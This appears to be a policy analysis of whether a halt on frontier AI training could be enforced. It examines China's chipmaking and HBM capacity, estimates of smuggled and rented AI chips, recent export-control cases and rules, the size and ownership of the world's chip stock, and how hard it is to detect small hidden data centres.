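Chinese memory production should keep growing after 2028. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, Epoch AI assumes China processes two million memory wafers a month and devotes 30% of them to HBM, which would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then make 12–18 million H100-equivalents a year. That would be half to three-quarters of what Nvidia is making in 2026, but less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. Epoch AI describes this as a rough calculation with very uncertain inputs.

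Huawei plans to make up for its larger transistors by stacking logic dies, a method it calls LogicFolding. By 2031, it aims to match the transistor density of a single layer of a 1.4-nanometre process with two layers of 5-nanometre-class logic. Huawei reports that its first partly stacked phone chip, due in 2026, has 54% more transistors per unit area.

AI chips are harder to stack because they are larger and run hotter. In the earlier example, where 70% of phone-sized dies work, about half of all two-die stacks would work. With 800-square-millimetre dies, only about 1% would work. Huawei's roadmap puts the first stacked Ascend chip in 2030, while Nvidia reportedly plans to stack much denser dies in 2028.

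China is in a better position in packaging. Its firms have assembled chips for foreign customers for decades, and export controls do not cover most of the machines for bonding dies together. A quick halt to the world's chip production would require Taiwan to close TSMC's packaging lines, but Chinese packaging plants could keep running even then.

Some people in the industry are more optimistic about China. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has set a goal of roughly 70% self-sufficiency in chips by 2028, according to American Affairs, but the remaining 30% could include the hardest parts to replace. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that China was "right behind us", though Nvidia was lobbying at the time for permission to sell there. SemiAnalysis thinks SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it made nothing else. That may well be true, but most of those dies would have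 no memory to go with them.

China is therefore unlikely to match American output before the mid-2030s. It would need EUV or a very successful version of LogicFolding, and the American designers would have to slow down. A halt to chip production outside China would stop their output entirely. If China refused to join the moratorium, it would be the only country still adding AI chips, and even at 1% of Nvidia's current pace it would gradually close the gap.

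### What Chinese chips have already trained

Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company, announced in 2026 that it had trained a model called LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 domestic AI chips. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, but uses only about 48 billion of them for each token, a word or piece of a word. Cunningham estimates its training compute with a standard rule of thumb:

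> training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters in use per token × number of tokens

Meituan trained it on about 35 trillion tokens, which works out to about 10^25 FLOP (6 × 4.8 × 10^10 × 3.5 × 10^13). MIRI's draft agreement would ban training altogether above a tenth of that amount.

Meituan did not name the chips it used to train LongCat, but said they had less than 80 gigabytes of memory. That rules out the Ascend 910C and 950 and suggests the older 910B or something similar. Cunningham calculates that the final run took about 33 days and finds Meituan's account consistent and technically feasible, though outsiders cannot confirm that the run went as smoothly as the company says. LongCat performs below the leading models. The run is also weaker evidence of self-sufficiency than the word "domestic" suggests, because TSMC made many of the dies for the 910B and Chinese firms bought the memory abroad. It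 does show that Chinese engineers can now keep 50,000 Chinese-designed chips working together for weeks.

DeepSeek has also made more use of Huawei's hardware since its failed attempt to train R2 on it. It optimised its V4 model, released as a preview in April 2026, for Huawei's Ascend chips, and Reuters reported that some of the training ran on them. In a leaked conversation with investors, founder Liang Wenfeng reportedly said that DeepSeek had about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwells. Cunningham considers that ratio reasonable for inference. For frontier training, however, matching one GB300, a recent version of Blackwell, takes eight to ten Ascends. The 16,000 chips could serve DeepSeek's users and handle much of the later stages of training, but there is no evidence that DeepSeek used them for V4's initial training, the most demanding stage.

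Satellite images give the clearest view of Huawei's own capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents in Ascend 910B and 910C chips and 170 megawatts of power for its computers. The estimate combines satellite images, which show when each building's cooling towers start running, with company disclosures and local figures on how full the racks are. Epoch AI expects the site to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents, a fifth of what New Carlisle already has, in early 2028, when a building for the Ascend 950 should open.

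### How long a Chinese training run would take

The training-time formula gives an estimate of how long clusters of this size would take to train a model. The 40% utilization used for Nvidia's chips is too favourable for Chinese chips, for which Huawei reported 30% in a training run on about 6,000 Ascends. Cunningham assumes that a large cluster would make progress only 40% to 75% of the time because of failures and restarts. The table assumes 30% utilization and progress 75% of the time, so the chips average 22.5% of their rated 16-bit speed. With 50,000 Ascend 950DTs, these assumptions reproduce Cunningham's estimate of 49 days for a run of 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

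| Chips | H100-equivalents | 10^25 FLOP (LongCat 2.0) | 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horinger, August 2026 | 81,000 | 6 days | 10 months | 21 months |
| Huawei's 2026 output of 950DTs with Chinese HBM | 120,000 | 4 days | 7 months | 14 months |
| Horinger, early 2028 | 141,000 | 4 days | 6 months | 12 months |
| A quarter of Huawei's 2028 output on Chinese HBM | 250,000 | 2 days | 3 months | 7 months |
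| All of Huawei's 2028 output on Chinese HBM | 1,000,000 | 12 hours | 26 days | 51 days |

One per cent of Nvidia's output in 2028 is thus a very large cluster. A government that gathered it in one place could repeat Grok 4's training run in under a month. Nvidia's total output affects how many such runs the United States could do at once and how many people could use the resulting models, but it has little bearing on whether China could do one.

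These training times are probably too short. Every run would take almost twice as long if the cluster made progress only 40% of the time, and nobody has reported a 30% utilization rate on hundreds of thousands of Ascends. A developer also has to run many experiments before the final run, which Cunningham thinks may account for a fifth or less of all the computing that goes into a model. If so, developing a model of Grok 4's size would take at least 17 months on a quarter of the 2028 output, or a little over four months on all of it. In peacetime, many companies would share those chips and use most of them for inference.

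A dangerous model might also need less compute than Grok 4 did. Some in the West have described Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, as a frontier-class model. Cunningham estimates that it took 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, a twentieth of Grok 4's total, assuming that Moonshot used as much data as Meituan did. MIRI's draft would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and about 3,400 Ascend 950DTs could reach that limit in a month. That is 1.4% of the number Huawei can make in 2026 with Chinese HBM.

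### Whether China would need "over a decade"

Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that copying the chip supply chain would take over a decade, which looks about right for EUV. UBS and the AI Futures Project reach similar conclusions, and ASML's chief executive said in 2024 that China was 10 to 15 years behind. AI could shorten the time needed.

China might not need a decade to train a dangerous model, because it does not have to copy the whole supply chain. It already has DUV machines, a foundry (SMIC) that can make 7-nanometre chips and a memory company (CXMT) that makes HBM. Scher and colleagues give a similar estimate, but they assume that governments have dismantled the supply chain everywhere. China would then have to close SMIC and CXMT, which no foreign government can order it to do.

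If China refused to join a halt, how long it would need would depend on what other countries withheld. If they stopped selling it only new lithography machines and HBM, Huawei could carry on with what it already has. Judging by the table, one year's output of 950DTs that use only Chinese memory could then complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in well under a year.

A stricter embargo that also covered spare parts, repairs and Japanese light-sensitive coatings would hurt China much more. Its installed DUV machines would gradually fail, and Aishengna's 25 or so machines by the end of 2027 would amount to about a seventh of the number that China imported between 2021 and 2024. Chinese firms would also have to learn to make coatings that they now barely produce. But a small industry could still supply a single large cluster. In an article about what China's five-year plan to 2030 might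 include, prominent Chinese academics and chip executives proposed completing a trial 7-nanometre line with only domestic equipment. If such a line processed 1,000 wafers a month at a 35% yield, it could supply the logic dies for 250,000 Ascend 950s in ten months. At a 10% yield, which may be more realistic for a trial line, this would take about three years.

Even under a strict embargo, China could probably train a model of Grok 4's size on new domestically made chips by the early 2030s, four to seven years from now. It could train one much sooner with chips it already has. A longer halt would require Beijing to agree to stop or monitor its factories. Inspectors would have few factories to watch at first, since SMIC makes most of China's advanced logic chips and CXMT makes most of its HBM. That number will likely grow because Huawei is building its own chip factories.

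## Chips that get past export controls

Chinese developers have trained most of their models on foreign chips. By 2025 they had used Chinese hardware for only two of the 22 notable models they developed entirely in China and whose hardware is known, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

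The United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has changed the rules several times since. This is the largest attempt by any government to keep AI chips from a determined buyer, so the number that reach China despite the controls is the best available measure of how many might escape inspectors during a halt.

### Where China's computing power comes from

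Aqib Zakaria's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (2026), published in the Chinese affairs newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that all the chips Chinese companies can use add up to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Epoch AI put the world total at about 20 million, so China had access to roughly a seventh of it.

| Channel | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Main contents |
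|---|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Nvidia chips, mostly made for the Chinese market |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | H100s, H200s and B200s |
| Sold by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C |
| Rented in data centres abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | Clusters in South-East Asia |

The figure for legal purchases is the most certain, because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100-equivalents from Chinese companies. Alibaba's chip division and Baidu together account for most of another 100,000. Zakaria does not subtract worn-out chips.

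Rental is the largest channel and one of the least certain. The biggest unknown is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for ByteDance. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* separately estimates the total at 670,000 to about 9 million H100-equivalents, with the low end more likely. Zakaria asked all four major American cloud companies what share of their computing serves Chinese firms, and none would say.

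Zakaria doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. A commenter replied that this delay should hardly matter, and that Chinese rules against sending user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle. The commenter is probably right about the delay, because although the chips in a cluster have to exchange data quickly with one another, the engineers who start the run can be on another continent.

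The chips in this total also differ in quality. Jensen Huang argued on a podcast in 2026 that China already has enough computing power to build frontier AI, because developers can make up for slower chips by using more of them. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* disputes this. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, for example, more than any other model in the count. But each has only about 15% of the arithmetic power of an H200, so together they come to 224,000 H100-equivalents. Their fast memory makes them good at inference, where Zakaria thinks they may beat the H100, but they are much less useful for training.

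### Checking the total against demand

Nick Corvino instead estimated China's compute from demand in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*. Corvino estimated that chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, surveillance and other uses keep the equivalent of 237,000 H100s busy around the clock. Chips that serve users are busy about 55% of the time, so this work requires about 431,000 H100 equivalents. Training requires about 128,000 more, which brings the minimum to about 558,000.

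Corvino then assumed that only 20% of all the chips China has obtained are working at any moment, and that the others are in transit, awaiting installation, idle between training runs or in reserve. Dividing 558,000 by 20% gives 2.8 million, the same as Zakaria's total.

The two did not compare numbers until both had finished, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Corvino's total depends on the assumption that 20% of the chips were working. That figure comes from conversations and from the range other people have suggested. If 30% were working, the total would fall to 1.9 million, and if 10% were, it would rise to 5.6 million.

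Zakaria's figures imply that the chips inside China, excluding rented ones, are equivalent to 1.8 million H100s. As a rough check, a reader of Zakaria's article pointed to a government speech that put the country's AI computing at 1.59 million petaFLOPS at the end of 2025 (one petaFLOPS is 10^15 operations per second). That equals about 1.6 million H100s if the speaker meant 16-bit operations. It is unclear whether the official total includes smuggled chips.

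Corvino estimates that all of China's developers together use only about 298 million H100-hours a year for training, including failed experiments. At 40% utilization, that is about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, somewhat less than xAI used to train Grok 4. If Corvino is right, Chinese companies had enough chips in total for a run of that size, but they would have had to gather enough of their best chips in one place and take them away from other work.

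### How analysts estimate smuggling

CNAS (2023) predicted that smugglers would bring only hundreds of controlled chips into China that year, or perhaps a few thousand. It attributed the early trade mainly to independent entrepreneurs but expected larger operations to follow. CNAS's median estimate for 2024, based on reports by six news organisations, was about 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Its researchers also found 132 offers of controlled chips on Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s, but they called this data patchy and probably unreliable.

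Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so the analysts use Monte Carlo simulations. Epoch AI, for example, estimated that between 20 and 200 sellers operated in China's grey market in 2025 and that a seller typically handled between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. A computer picks a number from each range, with likelier values coming up more often, and multiplies them to get one possible total. It repeats this many times (200,000 in Zakaria's simulation). The median is the middle total, and the 90% range leaves out the lowest and highest 5%. This method combines the uncertainties into a range for the total, but the accuracy of the result depends on the ranges the analyst chose.

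Zakaria's results are sensitive to new evidence. The simulation first gave a median of 240,000 H100-equivalents for 2025. After American prosecutors accused people associated with the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of equipment, Zakaria raised the simulation's lower bound, and the median rose to 312,000. For rented chips, Zakaria ran a similar simulation with a range for each known foreign cluster and a multiplier for undiscovered ones.

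Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) has the most detailed estimate. Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then find a user in China, so Epoch AI estimated the total once from each end:

- For diversion, it added up public allegations, reduced them to allow for false ones, and increased the result to cover undetected cases. It assumed that 10% to 80% of diversion comes to light, with a median of 25%. The result was about 530,000 H100-equivalents.
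- For resale, it multiplied the number of sellers by their sales and added chips that never pass through a broker. The result was about 700,000.

The combined estimate for chips smuggled into China is 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI compares this with the total computing power xAI owned at the time. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would make up most of the AI computing power inside China.

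| H100-equivalents smuggled | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 |

ChinaTalk's figure for 2024 comes from the same study as CNAS's but is higher because Zakaria assumed that all 140,000 chips were about as fast as an H100, while CNAS's model included many slower A100s. Correcting for this would lower ChinaTalk's total to about 415,000. Epoch AI's total is higher mainly because it includes more Blackwells, each equal to about 2.5 H100s. Both later estimates build on CNAS's work, so the three are not independent. The order of magnitude seems right, and the growth from 2024 to 2025 is probably real, but the totals could easily be off by a factor of two in either direction.

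### Supermicro and Megaspeed

The public allegations that Epoch AI collected cover about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of them.

The Supermicro prosecution is the larger case. In March 2026 the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* announced charges against Supermicro co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, contractor Ting-Wei Sun and a sales manager in Taiwan. Prosecutors say the scheme began around October 2023. The indictment specifies only $510 million worth of servers reaching China, in April and May 2025, but prosecutors also allege that most of what the intermediary company ordered went there. Epoch AI therefore assumed a value between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion. It estimates that the higher amount would have bought about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents.

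Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Supermicro is not a defendant and has cut ties with all three. According to the indictment, Sun helped stage dummy servers in December 2025 for a Commerce Department official who had come to inspect equipment that was already in China. This suggests that inspectors enforcing a halt would have to test the machines they are shown and check serial numbers.

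Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is a much less certain case. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips after its founding in 2023, but Nvidia's records of the company's sites covered only about 86,000. Epoch AI counts the other 50,000 as missing but allows that none of them may have gone to China.

On 3 December 2026, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He said he had seen no proof that Megaspeed was responsible. But AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's attempts to inspect shipments, and that Nvidia's top lawyer then stopped sales to it. The Justice Department is investigating. Huang maintained that Nvidia had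 obeyed the law and that the diversion happened among the customers of its customers' customers.

The other cases are far smaller, ranging from a student who handled six A100s to a case involving about 10,000 H100s. Small sellers may together move many chips, but the known cases suggest that most of the volume passes through a few large buyers. That would help enforcement, because a government can watch one company that orders tens of thousands of chips more easily than a hundred small traders.

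### TSMC's dies in Huawei's chips

Huawei also obtained processor dies from TSMC through an intermediary, although US rules forbid TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei. TSMC told the US government about a possible violation in October 2024, and Reuters reported in April 2025 that the company could face a fine of $1 billion or more. So many Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs contain these dies that a large part of the computing power ChinaTalk counts as coming from Chinese companies also got past export controls.

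For a halt, this case is in some ways more worrying than smuggled servers, because TSMC itself made what a customer ordered, and neither it nor the US government stopped the orders in time. Closing the factory would have prevented this, but keeping it open under supervision would require inspectors to know what each design is for and who will receive the chips.

The United States has since put more of this responsibility on manufacturers. Foundries and packaging companies must presume that an advanced processor from an unapproved designer is a restricted AI chip. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 leaves them fewer ways to overcome that presumption, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

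### What the rules have allowed

Much of China's foreign hardware arrived legally. Whenever Washington tightened the rules, Nvidia designed a new chip that complied with them. Epoch AI estimates that these chips made up about 15% of Nvidia's sales while their export was legal. ChinaTalk took the purchase figures in the table from Epoch AI's data.

| Period | What Nvidia could sell to China | Estimated purchases (H100-equivalents) |
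|---|---|---|
| 2020 to October 2022 | A100 | 62,000 |
| October 2022 to October 2023 | A800 and H800, with slower connections between chips | 155,000 |
| Early 2024 to April 2025 | H20, with much less arithmetic power | 224,000 |
| From July 2025 | H20 again, but China restricted imports | – |
| 2026 | H200, case by case | Orders unconfirmed when ChinaTalk counted |

The H800 was about as fast as the H100 at arithmetic, and DeepSeek used it to train its V3 model. In their first year, the 2022 controls therefore did little to prevent frontier training.

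Decisions about legal sales can matter more than smuggling. IFP estimated that if Washington banned all AI chip exports to China in 2026 and nobody smuggled any, the United States would gain 31 times as much AI computing power as China that year. Approving the B30A, a reduced version of Blackwell, would shrink that ratio to less than four. President Trump refused to allow the B30A but later accepted sales of the older H200.

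According to a forecast posted online, H200s would provide about 60% of the computing power that China acquires in 2026, and Huawei's domestic chips about 25%. Smuggled chips and Ascends that foreign factories made illegally would supply the rest. The total would equal 320,000 Nvidia B300s, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. The forecaster estimated this would be enough to train six models of Grok 4's size at the same time. Most of this computing power depended on the US and Chinese governments allowing the H200 shipments.

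### Renting chips in other countries

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could generally rent chips abroad that they were not allowed to import. Senate Banking Committee Chair Tim Scott cited reports that Chinese developers were using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to speed up their work (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

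The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls within the Commerce Department, says the 19 November rule is meant to bring remote access into line with the existing limits on shipping chips (BIS, 2026). Data centres now need a licence for advanced chips if they provide "significant" computing power to companies that have their headquarters or parent company in China. Exporters also need a licence to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the buyer is a qualifying American company. The US government cited the risk of diversion as its reason for adding these five countries.

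The rule is too new for anyone to measure its effect. In November 2026, *The Business Times* article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost all access to these chips. If the report is right, at least one leading Chinese company depends heavily on hardware that other governments could switch off.

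Rented chips are a much smaller problem for a halt than smuggled ones because they sit in known data centres, whose operators have contracts and power bills. Malaysia or Singapore could order an operator to disconnect a customer the same day. However, governments seeking a halt would need those countries to cooperate and would need to know who the customers are.

### Chip tracking and the bills before Congress

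Three export-control bills are now part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Scott gave the last approval they needed on 3 December, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the text came out on 8 December. It would ban the export of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months, require companies to track their chips, and write into law a licence requirement for remote access. Another part would press allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment. The ban would still allow H200 sales.

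The tracking requirement comes from the Chip Security Act. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism for exported chips, which could be a location check or periodic inspections at the buyer's site. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) argues that "periodic" inspections give the owner time to move things, and that inspectors should arrive at random or at very short notice, as they do at nuclear sites. She also considers the deadlines far too long. Rehman has no legal training, but her criticism of announced inspections fits what prosecutors allege in the Supermicro case.

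In 2025, CNAS proposed making location checks a condition of export licences. Owners outside the United States would have to prove periodically that their chips were not in China. Such checks would have made the Supermicro scheme much harder to sustain for two years, because the missing chips would not have responded. But a chip can respond only when it is switched on, and Huang testified that computers often sit in boxes for weeks or months before being installed. A useful rule would therefore need a deadline after which a chip that hasn't responded counts as missing.

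### What the leaked chips could train

Smuggled chips make up about 3% of the world's supply by Epoch AI's median estimate, but they would be enough for frontier training if somebody gathered them in one place. The table uses the training-time formula with the usual 40% utilization and a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents.

| Chips | H100-equivalents | Share of world total | 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) | 10^27 FLOP |
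|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged in the Supermicro case | 141,000 | 0.7% | 3 months | 7 months |
| Epoch AI, low end | 290,000 | 1.5% | 50 days | 100 days |
| ChinaTalk, median | 452,000 | 2.3% | 32 days | 64 days |
| Epoch AI, median | 660,000 | 3% | 22 days | 44 days |
| Epoch AI, high end | 1.6 million | 8% | 9 days | 18 days |

These times are a theoretical minimum, because the chips went to many buyers over two years and not all of the chip models work well together. Zakaria adds that Nvidia would not service a large smuggled cluster, and that it is unclear how well other engineers could repair one. But Corvino thinks China's training clusters depend on its best chips, including smuggled Blackwells, so some of the smuggled chips are probably already working together.

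If the limit on training compute is low, even a single delivery would be dangerous. One broker reportedly arranged an order of 2,400 H100s for $120 million. That many chips could perform 10^24 FLOP of training, the limit in MIRI's draft agreement, in about 12 days.

### Whether a halt would leak as badly

The record of export controls gives good reason to doubt that governments can track chips after they are sold. Smuggled chips can fetch 1.5 to 2 times their original price. CNAS estimated that the smugglers in three reported cases made about $140 million, while BIS had about $55 million a year to enforce all export controls. The Supermicro scheme allegedly ran for more than two years before the indictment, much longer than a frontier training run takes, although BIS had put shipments to the intermediary on hold some time earlier.

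A halt would also have to meet a higher standard than export controls, which can succeed despite leaks as long as China ends up with much less computing power than the United States. A halt fails if one group assembles enough chips to train one prohibited model. If 1% of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents went missing and one group collected them all, that group could repeat Grok 4's training run in about ten weeks.

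Even so, export controls are a poor test of what governments could do if they tried harder. American companies may sell AI chips to most of the world, and until November they could send them to Malaysia and Singapore without a licence. Nobody keeps a complete register of where the chips go next. BIS's budget was $191 million when CNAS wrote, and the White House had asked for $313 million. Either sum is tiny compared with the trade the bureau supervises, when Nvidia earned $111 billion from computing hardware in the nine months to October 2025. China does nothing to help enforce the controls, and selling these chips is legal there.

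The evidence from smuggling matters more for some kinds of halt than for others. If governments stopped production, smugglers would have no new chips to divert. Epoch AI thinks about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, which Nvidia had only begun to ship in quantity around the start of that year. Because Blackwells are much faster than the other smuggled chips, they made up roughly 70% of the smuggled computing power. A moratorium on production would have prevented nearly all of the Blackwell smuggling. Smugglers could then get chips only from existing owners, and an owner of a registered cluster would have to explain any missing chips. But prices would rise, which would tempt some owners to sell.

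A monitored halt that lets factories keep making AI chips would be much more exposed to diversion, because every new chip could be diverted. The Supermicro case suggests that chips are most at risk after they leave the manufacturer. Inspectors would therefore have to follow each chip from the packaging plant to a registered data centre, as MIRI's draft requires. The tracking rules before Congress are a first step, but they apply only to exports, so they would not cover chips inside the United States.

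China's participation would make the largest difference. If Beijing joined a halt, Chinese police could search for the chips that Chinese companies now buy openly, and sellers would lose their market. If it stayed out, the controls would still have to work against a government that wants them to fail. Neither a moratorium nor better tracking would recover the several hundred thousand H100-equivalents that are probably in China already, and no foreign register lists their owners.

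## The chips that already exist and whether they could be found

The supply chain's chokepoints give governments power over the new AI chips that factories make each year, but not over the chips that companies have already bought. This is a gap in the case for a halt, and the smuggled chips in China are a small part of it. A halt therefore also requires governments to find the existing chips and supervise them.

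### The size of the stock

By the end of 2025 companies had bought AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Perhaps 12 to 16 million of these were running, since new chips can take one or two quarters to install. The other 4 to 8 million were on their way to a data centre or waiting inside one. Chips that aren't running yet use no electricity and need no cooling, so inspectors would have to find them through sales and shipping records.

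Some sources count physical chips, while others count H100-equivalents. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) gives a world total of 20.2 million chips, but its figures must be H100-equivalents, because it attributes only 1.12 million to China. Epoch AI's sales table lists about 3 million chips that were made by Huawei or designed by Nvidia for the Chinese market, and these amount to about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Worldwide, the table lists about 21 million physical chips, even without complete figures for the last quarter of 2025. This happens to be close to the total in H100-equivalents because millions of less powerful chips offset the powerful Blackwells. One of Google's older TPU v5e chips counts as a fifth of an H100, while a Blackwell B200 counts as two and a half.

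The stock tripled in 2025, and in May 2026 Epoch AI expected similar growth that year. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put growth in computing capacity slightly lower, at 2.6-fold over a year. Epoch AI also reports that the capacity chip companies add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023.

Nvidia alone should add about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, according to the estimate used earlier to compare it with Huawei. That is more than all chip companies combined had sold by the end of 2025. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second.

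If the stock grows 2.6- to 3-fold in 2026, it will reach 52 to 60 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. The calculations below use 55 million. Almost two-thirds of that computing power would be in chips less than a year old.

### How long the chips last

Epoch AI estimates that AI chips typically last three to six years, though the exact figure is disputed. Many chips from 2023 or earlier are probably still in use. Epoch AI does not subtract worn-out chips from its totals, because sales are growing so fast that retirements hardly change the totals.

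Chips can also become obsolete while they still work. According to Epoch AI, older generations of Nvidia chips have tended to make up less than half of the computing power of all Nvidia chips about four years after their introduction. But their share shrinks because Nvidia keeps selling better chips. If production stopped, a Blackwell bought in 2026 would still be one of the best chips in the world ten years later, if it still worked. Its owner would have good reason to repair it and keep broken chips for parts.

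Only physical failure would then reduce the stock, and it would do so slowly. Most of the chips would work until about 2029 if they lasted three years, or until about 2032 if they lasted six, and some would last much longer. As an illustration, if half of the surviving chips failed every three years, a stock of 55 million H100-equivalents would take about 27 years to fall below 100,000. Governments therefore could not simply wait for the stock to wear out, although Barnett and colleagues are right that short-lived chips help a production moratorium.

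### Who owns the chips

The five largest American cloud and internet companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, own over 70% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI calculates that their share was 63% in early 2024. Google alone has about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total. Chinese companies own just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips. The US government could therefore supervise most of this computing power by dealing with five companies that already report to regulators and shareholders.

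Visiting only the well-known AI developers would miss many of the chips. OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power together used less than half of the world's total. The rest did other work, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see on Instagram, but many of those chips could also train a frontier model.

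The remaining owners are harder to list. Epoch AI thinks the most important are probably "neoclouds", newer companies that rent out AI chips. The largest neocloud, CoreWeave, has 850 megawatts of data centres, and there are at least dozens of others. Other buyers include ordinary businesses and national laboratories. Projects backed by governments outside the United States accounted for about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, though companies own most of that hardware.

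Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents to named companies. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese buyers and 3.36 million to other buyers. They expect that researchers could trace much of this remainder too, which would leave around a million with no known owner. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

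This limit is uncertain. Epoch AI acknowledges that most of the sales estimates behind it could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5, so the error in the total could easily exceed a million H100-equivalents. "Traced" here means only that Epoch AI has attributed estimated sales to an owner, based on company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. It does not record which country the chips are in, and a company that appears in the data may have passed some of its chips on. The limit also rises as the stock grows. If 5% of 55 million H100-equivalents had no known owner, 2.75 million would be untraced.

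### Why hidden chips are the hardest part to control

*How to Catch a GPU*, which Koopmanschap and Barten published in July 2026 for the Existential Risk Observatory, divides the enforcement of an AI agreement into three problems:

- Preventing escape: inspectors must make sure that nobody uses the chips in monitored sites for prohibited work.
- Preventing uncontrolled acquisition: every new chip must go to a monitored site.
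- Detecting hidden capacity: governments must find the existing chips outside monitored sites, if there are enough of them together to break the agreement.

As a last resort, governments can cut the power to a monitored site if they cannot tell what its chips are doing, and they can stop chip production if they cannot track new chips. Neither measure depends much on how many chips a dangerous model needs. But governments cannot cut the power to a site they have not found, and smaller sites are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect detection to fail first as the number of chips needed falls.

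A comparison of eight proposals for controlling AI through its hardware found that they focus most on monitored sites. The proposals by Aguirre and by Al Ramiah and colleagues include none of the eight detection methods in the comparison, which range from satellites to protection for whistleblowers. The search is easier if governments prevent new chips from escaping, because they then have to find the hidden stock only once, at the start of the agreement.

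### How small a data centre can researchers find?

A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, so its cooling equipment is the best clue for identifying it from above. The table shows how this clue becomes less useful as sites get smaller. The power figures and descriptions come from Koopmanschap and Barten, who took the data centre counts from a 2023 study.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Data centres of at least this size |
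|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335–1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | Between about 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000–30,000 |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space, but a row of cooling towers beside such a small building looks odd. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. The equipment for 1,000 H100-equivalents doesn't stand out, and 100 H100-equivalents fit into a 12-metre container.

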